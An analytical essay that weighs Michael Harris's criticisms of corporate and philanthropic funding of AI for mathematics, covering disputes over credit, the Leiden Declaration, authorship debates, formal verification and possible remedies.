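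The New York Times ran the story on 8 June under the headline "They Spent Years on a Math Problem. Then They Were Scooped by A.I." Harris discussed the report in Silicon Reckoner the following month. He praised the reaction of the topologist Patrick Massot, with whom he has strong disagreements, for holding to the core values of mathematics. He also recounted that when Avigad and Han were both at a DARPA meeting, Avigad "let him have it". Avigad said the company's behaviour "wasn't good for math; it wasn't good for anybody". Han said that the "fear and Ludditivism" he met with had "hardened my resolve" to formalize all of mathematics.

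Harris calls the episode piracy and compares Han to Al Capone, which goes too far. The team had published its code and, in December 2025, openly invited AI companies to take part. Math, Inc. agreed to a joint announcement and promised to help clean up the code, and Poiroux is now a coauthor of the team's paper. The company's fault was working in secret for two months on something it knew other people were doing. Mathematicians scoop each other too, but they often ask around first. When someone else suddenly solves a student's problem, the student loses the experience of solving it as well as the credit.

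DARPA funds the work of Math, Inc., which thanks the agency's expMath programme in its announcement. In the joint paper, Poiroux acknowledges the programme's support for developing Gauss, and he and Viazovska acknowledge the AI for Math Fund's support for research in Lausanne. The fund therefore supported people on both sides of the dispute, and public money helped to build the system that caused it. The public funding fits Harris's wider argument about governments, but it makes "industry money" too narrow a description. The start-up also had a commercial reason to want a spectacular result, since its announcement ends by inviting readers to register for early access to Gauss.

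### Credit for the Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. Proving this is half of a Millennium problem. The company gave its material to five outside experts led by the physicist David Gross. Their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reports that the proof does not properly credit the earlier work on which it rests. The experts also found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak, so they wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

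This is better evidence for Harris's case than the Aletheia author list, because the experts who reached the verdict had read the proof and accepted the mathematics. It is unclear from the statement whose work is missing or whether OpenAI's staff or its model was at fault. Human authors also omit references, but a company that can produce proofs faster than anyone can trace the earlier work behind them will omit more unless it makes a real effort to find that work.

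The committee was largely responsible for the secrecy in this case. Lausson (2026) reported in *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* that nine mathematicians had called on OpenAI to publish the proofs without delay. The academics on the committee had decided to hold the material back while they checked the proof and whether the credit was fair, partly to protect other academics' credit. The committee has since dropped that policy and released everything it had.

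### What researchers choose to work on

Companies track the progress of their AI models with benchmarks, which are sets of problems they can score a model on. Harris drew up his own benchmark in 2025, publishing the first two questions in April and the full list in July. In Boston Review, he objects that every benchmark proposed so far for mathematical reasoning consists of specific problems to solve. He cites an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and others in which relying too much on AI for such problems can destroy all human knowledge. Harris considers a flood of superficially plausible papers the more immediate danger.

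Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Of those who answered the question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said they had become less likely to do so over the previous couple of months.

Some respondents had already changed how they worked. One had been put off at least two projects by the risk that somebody would solve a well-known conjecture with a single prompt. Another had become afraid to discuss unfinished work, which they used to enjoy. A third advised against mentioning open problems or future directions in papers. A gift economy would break down this way, with people holding back ideas because somebody else can use them faster.

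The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, and its authors warn against treating it as rigorous. It also can't separate the effect of money from the effect of the technology. A charity's model could scoop a student just as thoroughly as OpenAI's. Corporate money matters here mainly because it made the models so good so quickly, and because companies gain publicity by solving lists of open problems.

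Money has a more direct effect on who can use the models. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a grant from the AI for Math Fund, wrote on his blog that any PhD student not paying $200 a month for the best models was "crazy". He had learned that Harvard gave its mathematicians, from PhD students to faculty, free access to Anthropic's Fable. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) mentions a scheme to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its models. Among the 181 survey respondents who said how they paid for a subscription, 62% used their own money at least in part, and 12% had free access from a company.

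Harris sees academics being "frog-marched" into AI subscriptions. Buzzard's advice suggests that people subscribe mainly because the tools are useful, although a student whose rivals all subscribe may still feel forced to. Free access saves students money, but a department that reorganizes its research around a free model will be in a weak position if the company starts charging.

Respondents also feared job losses. One imagined an administrator comparing $2,000 of computing for a professor with a $40,000-a-year postdoc. The survey records these expectations, but neither it nor Harris gives a count of any posts or grants that universities have cut because of AI.

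The charge of secrecy has less force against philanthropy such as the AI for Math Fund, whose tools and datasets anyone can use. That openness does less to answer the charge of steering, because if a project would not have happened without the fund, the fund has changed what somebody works on. But applicants propose the projects themselves.

XTX's £26 million for pure mathematics in British universities is worth about $35 million at $1.35 to the pound, not far below the $41.5 million that the firm and its founder have put into AI for mathematics. A donor who valued mathematics only as material for AI would have little reason to give so much to pure mathematics.

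### Two hundred PhDs a year for 500 years

Harris writes that the United States lost 200 mathematics PhDs this year, and that the market value of the laboratories and start-ups pursuing AI for mathematics could fund that many every year for the next 500 years. Those 100,000 PhDs would cost $30 billion at an illustrative $300,000 each for several years of stipend, tuition and overheads.

Whether the claim holds depends on which companies it includes. Harris mentions "established industry labs" together with start-ups like Axiom. If that includes Google, he is far too cautious. Google's parent, Alphabet, was worth about $3 trillion in autumn 2025, enough for 50,000 years. But most of that value comes from advertising and other businesses unrelated to proving theorems.

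The figure is much smaller if only the specialist start-ups are counted. Harris says that Harmonic has raised over $250 million, enough to pay for about 830 PhDs, or four years' worth. Investors usually value a start-up at several times what it has raised. Even a valuation of ten times that amount would pay for only about 42 years of PhDs, and it would take twelve companies of that size to reach 500 years.

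Market value is also the wrong figure to compare with a research budget. It is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it reflects what investors expect a company to earn in future. Nobody holds that sum in cash, and trying to sell all the shares at once would drive the price down.

Spending is a fairer comparison, and it supports Harris's argument better. One year's 200 PhDs would cost $60 million on the same assumption. The $41.5 million from XTX and its founder would cover about 138 of them. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 was $91 billion, which averages more than $60 million every six hours, enough to cover all 200.

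## Who should decide how mathematics uses AI

Spending on that scale can make the companies' plans for mathematics look inevitable, and Harris thinks his colleagues have been too quick to see them that way. In July 2026 he opened a post in Silicon Reckoner with the Guardian columnist Zoe Williams's remark that Tony Blair had described globalisation as inexorable, like the weather. He complains that mathematicians talk about AI in the same way. But people choose which AI systems to build, who pays for them and who may use them, and Harris wants mathematicians to argue about those choices.

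### The workshop grades

Harris graded the talks at the 2023 National Academies workshop on context, access, externalities, democracy and "cluefulness". Context covered motives in general and the habit of exaggerating progress to attract investment. In a 2026 post, he said he would now also consider market signals about whether the industry's business model can last. Externalities are harmful effects on outsiders, and his examples elsewhere are energy use, water use and carbon emissions. He explains cluefulness only by its opposite, mathematicians' determination to ignore something however loud it gets. The 2026 post lists access and democracy without defining them.

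Harris's complaint applies well to a talk by Jordan Ellenberg, summarized in the National Academies proceedings *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023). Ellenberg argued that mathematicians have always met strange new phenomena, grown familiar with them and eventually understood the structure underneath. That describes the history of number theory, but an AI model, unlike the whole numbers, is designed, and a company can change or withdraw it while mathematicians are still getting used to it.

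The programme came closer to addressing who controls the technology than Harris's marks suggest, though. The Booz Allen Hamilton speaker whose presence troubled him was Stella Biderman, who also represented EleutherAI, a group that builds open AI models. The National Academies (2023) agenda lists Biderman's subject as the concentration of machine learning capabilities and open-source alternatives.

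### Harris and Tao

In January 2025 the Joint Mathematics Meetings, the big annual conference of American mathematicians, took AI as its official theme. Harris spoke there in a session on the social context of mathematics and posted his slides that March under the title "Mechanization of mathematics: who decides?" He had already explained in Silicon Reckoner that he meant to point out what Terence Tao had left out of "Machine-Assisted Proof", the opening article in the January issue of the Notices of the American Mathematical Society.

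The article does not discuss the investors and government contracts behind AI, or its environmental impact. Tao writes that he sees no reason why software should not take over pages of calculation "as technology advances", and Harris objects that this makes technology sound as if it advances by itself. He also dislikes Tao's phrase "project manager" for the person who divides a large proof into pieces for others to work on, some of whom need not understand the whole. Tao had compared the role to software development in a London lecture the previous July. Harris would have preferred to call this person a conductor, a choreographer or a team leader.

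The division of labour matters more than the choice of word. Harris recalls Gaspard de Prony, who divided the calculation of logarithm tables among many workers and marvelled that the least intelligent made the fewest errors. Harris fears a similar future for people who fill in pieces of somebody else's proof.

Tao sees the same arrangement as a way to let more people in. He thinks mathematics lacks the large projects of other sciences because everyone on a team has to trust everyone else's mathematics, which becomes harder as the team grows. A proof assistant removes much of the problem by checking each contribution. Different people can then supply the conceptual and technical skill, and the public could join in, as they already do in astronomy and biology. When the moderator in London pointed out that this kind of work doesn't advance careers, Tao replied that funding agencies would have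 to find new ways to measure it.

Tao also said that private companies have "orders of magnitude more resources" and that academics cannot compete in building the biggest models. He wanted research on lighter models that could run on a laboratory computer, and thought public funding could help with this.

Harris and Tao agree on this, and Harris ends his post by repeating Tao's line about public funding. He is disappointed only that Tao did not ask how society might change so that academics could compete. Tao has since moved closer to Harris's position. He endorsed the Leiden Declaration in a public lecture in July 2026 and signed the Fields medallists' declaration in September.

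Wider participation has proved more fragile than Tao hoped. Harris quotes the philosopher Fenner Tanswell, who took Math, Inc.'s completion of the sphere-packing project as a warning. In Tanswell's worst case, people can no longer contribute to any open project because rival companies' AI agents finish it first.

Harris's contrast between weather and choice also leaves out competition. *Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a "prisoner's dilemma" that pushes people and organizations to adopt AI before they have weighed the drawbacks. They might all prefer to move slowly, but any that slow down alone fall behind. Mathematicians therefore have more power if they act together, which is the best argument for a collective statement.

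### The Leiden Declaration

About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in September 2025. Sixteen of them, including Harris, spent the next eight months drafting a declaration. Harris writes in Silicon Reckoner (2026) that the drafters' relations to AI were "extremely varied". Rodrigo Ochigame, another drafter, says in Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* that the process "tested everyone's patience".

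The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) starts from the position that mathematicians can choose whether and how to use AI. One threat it lists is that researchers will come to favour questions because machines can handle them rather than because experts think them important. It does not call for a ban on AI use.

Individual mathematicians should disclose the tools and computing they use, take responsibility for correctness, and try to credit earlier work. They should also consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would be enough, even if it delays the result. Societies and non-profit funders should write rules for journals, draft licences that forbid training on papers without consent, and give researchers access to lawyers for dealings with companies. They should also support public laboratories that take no money from industry. Policymakers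 should regulate the industry, pay for public computing, and consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

The drafters had less leverage over companies, and they concede that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions. They ask that collaborations with industry meet the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues and let everyone involved speak openly about company policy.

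The Declaration warns mathematicians that they risk becoming complicit in warfare and mass surveillance if they fail to act. It says they should evaluate the consequences of their research and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work", and that governments should oversee the industry's part in military and surveillance programmes. But it does not tell mathematicians to refuse military money, so a researcher could sign it and still work on DARPA's expMath.

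The International Mathematical Union, which represents mathematicians worldwide, endorsed the text. So did the journal Nature, in an editorial that Leiden University reproduced in *Leiden is gaining a reputation for hosting meetings on integrity in science* (2026). The number of signatures grew from about 130 at the launch on 2 June to more than 2,100 by 11 June and more than 3,300 by August. Harris calls the result "something of a consensus among mathematicians". The number is large for the profession, but signing does not commit anyone to a particular policy. The Union's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, said he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

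Harris checked the Declaration's signatories on 31 July and found nobody who gave Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation. Several people from the start-up Axiom had signed, and one from Harmonic. He deduces in Silicon Reckoner that the technology industry is hostile to the Declaration. He may be right, but employees might also not sign because they personally disagree with it or prefer not to speak for an employer.

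### Gowers, Hales and authorship

Tim Gowers took part in the Leiden workshop and is glad that the Declaration exists, but he had not signed it by the end of July. His main doubt, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, is about the recommendation to "affirm the humanity of authorship", which reserves credit and responsibility for people. He imagines an AI that reads the literature, picks problems, solves them and formalizes its own solutions, which would leave humans with nothing to take credit for. He also does not see why mathematicians should resist such a future merely because a tiny part of the population enjoys solving problems slowly. He points out that most stars have no name, and that people might get used to theorems credited to no one.

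He also questions what right authors lose when a machine learns from their papers, since mathematicians are delighted when a colleague does. The Declaration defends the present journal system, but he would welcome its collapse.

But Gowers shares Harris's deeper fear. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, the libraries would survive, but reviving the tradition would take decades. AI could have a similar effect if people no longer saw a reason to spend years becoming experts. To prevent this, Gowers would give most of the credit for an AI's proof to whoever explains it well, and less to the person who typed the prompt.

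He is less worried about autonomy. If a company produced a lot of dull research, he argues, it could not use its money to make mathematicians find the work interesting. They would say that the company had done X but not Y, and the company would feel challenged to do Y. This gives mathematicians influence, but only as long as companies want their approval, and it doesn't help a student whose problem the company solves along the way.

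Thomas Hales, who led the formalization of the Kepler proof, told Harris at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that he, too, had not signed partly because of authorship. He and Gowers both think an AI is the rightful author of OpenAI's counterexample to the Erdős conjecture.

Harris replies that authorship is a social convention, which people settle politically. He cites particle physics, where in 1988 the team building a detector at Stanford decided that all its physicists would be authors of its physics papers, years before the detector had measured anything. A team at Fermilab later required twelve hours of work a week for authorship. Harris would reserve authorship for someone who intends to be an author. He also argues from the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal that responsibility falls on people rather than equipment, since courts argued for decades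 over who was to blame and nobody proposed holding the tank responsible.

Harris is right that the profession has to decide who counts as an author, since mathematics can't settle the question by proof. But that doesn't favor his own rule over the alternative. Gowers was already making a political argument about which rules would preserve mathematical culture. A journal could also separate credit from responsibility by recording that an AI found a proof while still requiring a named person to answer for the errors.

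### Formal proofs and weapons

Harris and Hales had another argument in Philadelphia, over Harris's idea of stipulating in his future papers that nobody may formalize them. Harris was considering this partly because he finds formalizing research "almost always" a waste of time and partly to assert that people can still decide how others use their work. Hales called the idea irresponsible. As Harris recounts it, Hales suggested that Harris's example would license industry to build bridges that collapse and airplanes that crash. Hales later explained that he had not meant literal bridges and airplanes, and mentioned notorious software bugs that had caused catastrophes or could have.

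Harris accepts that formal methods matter for software, but he finds Hales's prospect remote. He is "thoroughly convinced" that formalized mathematics will instead accompany autonomous weapons and reliable mass surveillance.

Engineers already use formal verification for both civilian and military purposes. In 2003 a program called Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of certain errors, such as division by zero. In 2015 hackers working for DARPA failed to take over an unmanned military helicopter after engineers had rebuilt key parts of its software with machine-checked proofs. The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton is now promoting such methods to the US government. In its magazine, *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy* (Chaffee, 2026) recommends them for federal missions whose software has to make decisions in "adversarial" conditions.

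A proof that software meets its specification is as useful in a drone as in an airliner, so Harris has good reason to expect military demand. But checking a flight controller takes logic and arithmetic, and hardly any of the number theory he writes about. His papers could contribute to weapons indirectly, since formal versions would give companies more material for training AI models, which they could then sell to armed forces. The Declaration also makes this argument, which is more convincing than the prediction about formalized mathematics itself.

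The same distance weakens Hales's accusation. De Moura is right that an error in critical software can have massive consequences, but aircraft makers don't need a formal version of Harris's work. If he refused, it would have almost no effect on safety or weapons.

### The advisory group and the Harvard summit

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, in training since 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems besides Navier–Stokes. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI presents nine mathematicians as advisers on how to release such results. They include Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood and Ulrike Tillmann, the newly elected president of the International Mathematical Union.

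OpenAI first approached some of AGMAI's members about an external advisory board. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead, which offers advice to any AI company with a large effect on mathematics. The members have no power over what a company does. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that they are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements".

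AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations of 29 September, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), begin with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. The rest is advice on releasing results responsibly if the companies continue such tests, which they did with the Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs.

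Harris's posts on the Declaration and on Tao predate the group, but his argument suggests how he might judge it. A commenter in a Silicon Reckoner discussion thread argued that the experience of mathematicians inside the laboratories is not particularly relevant and that people should look at what executives tell investors. By that standard, the test is whether a company ever delays or cancels an announcement because the nine unpaid advisers asked, and their good faith is irrelevant.

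Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October and took a friendlier position than Harris. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends "sustained partnerships" with industry and government, guided by the mathematics community. These partnerships should advance human understanding and AI safety as well as discovery, and put people first, especially trainees. The participants also want universities to change what they reward and funders to give priority to students and early-career researchers. Harris would probably agree with much of this, but "guided" could mean anything from having a veto to attending meetings.

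People outside mathematics also have a claim to decide how it uses AI. Venkatesh writes in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* that the changes "must be renegotiated amongst its practitioners and with society". Taxpayers fund much of mathematics and might want quick answers more than the understanding that mathematicians value. Harris graded others on democracy, so to be consistent he should include the public in the decision.

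### Which remedies could bind a private funder

Harris would require any grant proposal for mechanizing mathematics to include energy, carbon and water ratings, like the energy ratings on new appliances. The National Science Foundation could require this of its own applicants, but XTX Markets and Alex Gerko would be free to ignore it. Applicants would also struggle to rate a project that relies on a commercial model, since companies often don't disclose what their systems consume, a complaint Ochigame made about OpenAI.

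Public funding and small models would not bind a private donor either, but they would put researchers in a stronger position to refuse a donor's terms. A model small enough to run on a laboratory computer is unlikely to compete on problems like Navier–Stokes, though it might be good enough for more routine work, such as searching the literature.

A right to refuse formalization would be the hardest to enforce. Copyright protects the wording of a proof but not its ideas, so anyone could write the same argument in Lean. Harris acknowledges this, comparing his power to enforce such a right to that of the Lenape people to enforce their treaty with William Penn. The right would matter more if journals made formal proofs compulsory. Harris (2021) raised that possibility in *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, asking whether mathematicians would soon see machine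 verification as obligatory. Yet the Declaration he helped to draft encourages authors to supply formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate".

Only laws and contracts can bind a private funder directly. A government could regulate AI companies, and a university could refuse a gift or insist on open publication before accepting it. A nonprofit runs the AI for Math Fund, so the Declaration's advice to nonprofit funders applies to it but isn't binding. Journals can influence funders indirectly, because they can require disclosure from every author, whoever pays for the research. They can't require it from a company that announces a theorem on its own website, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes.
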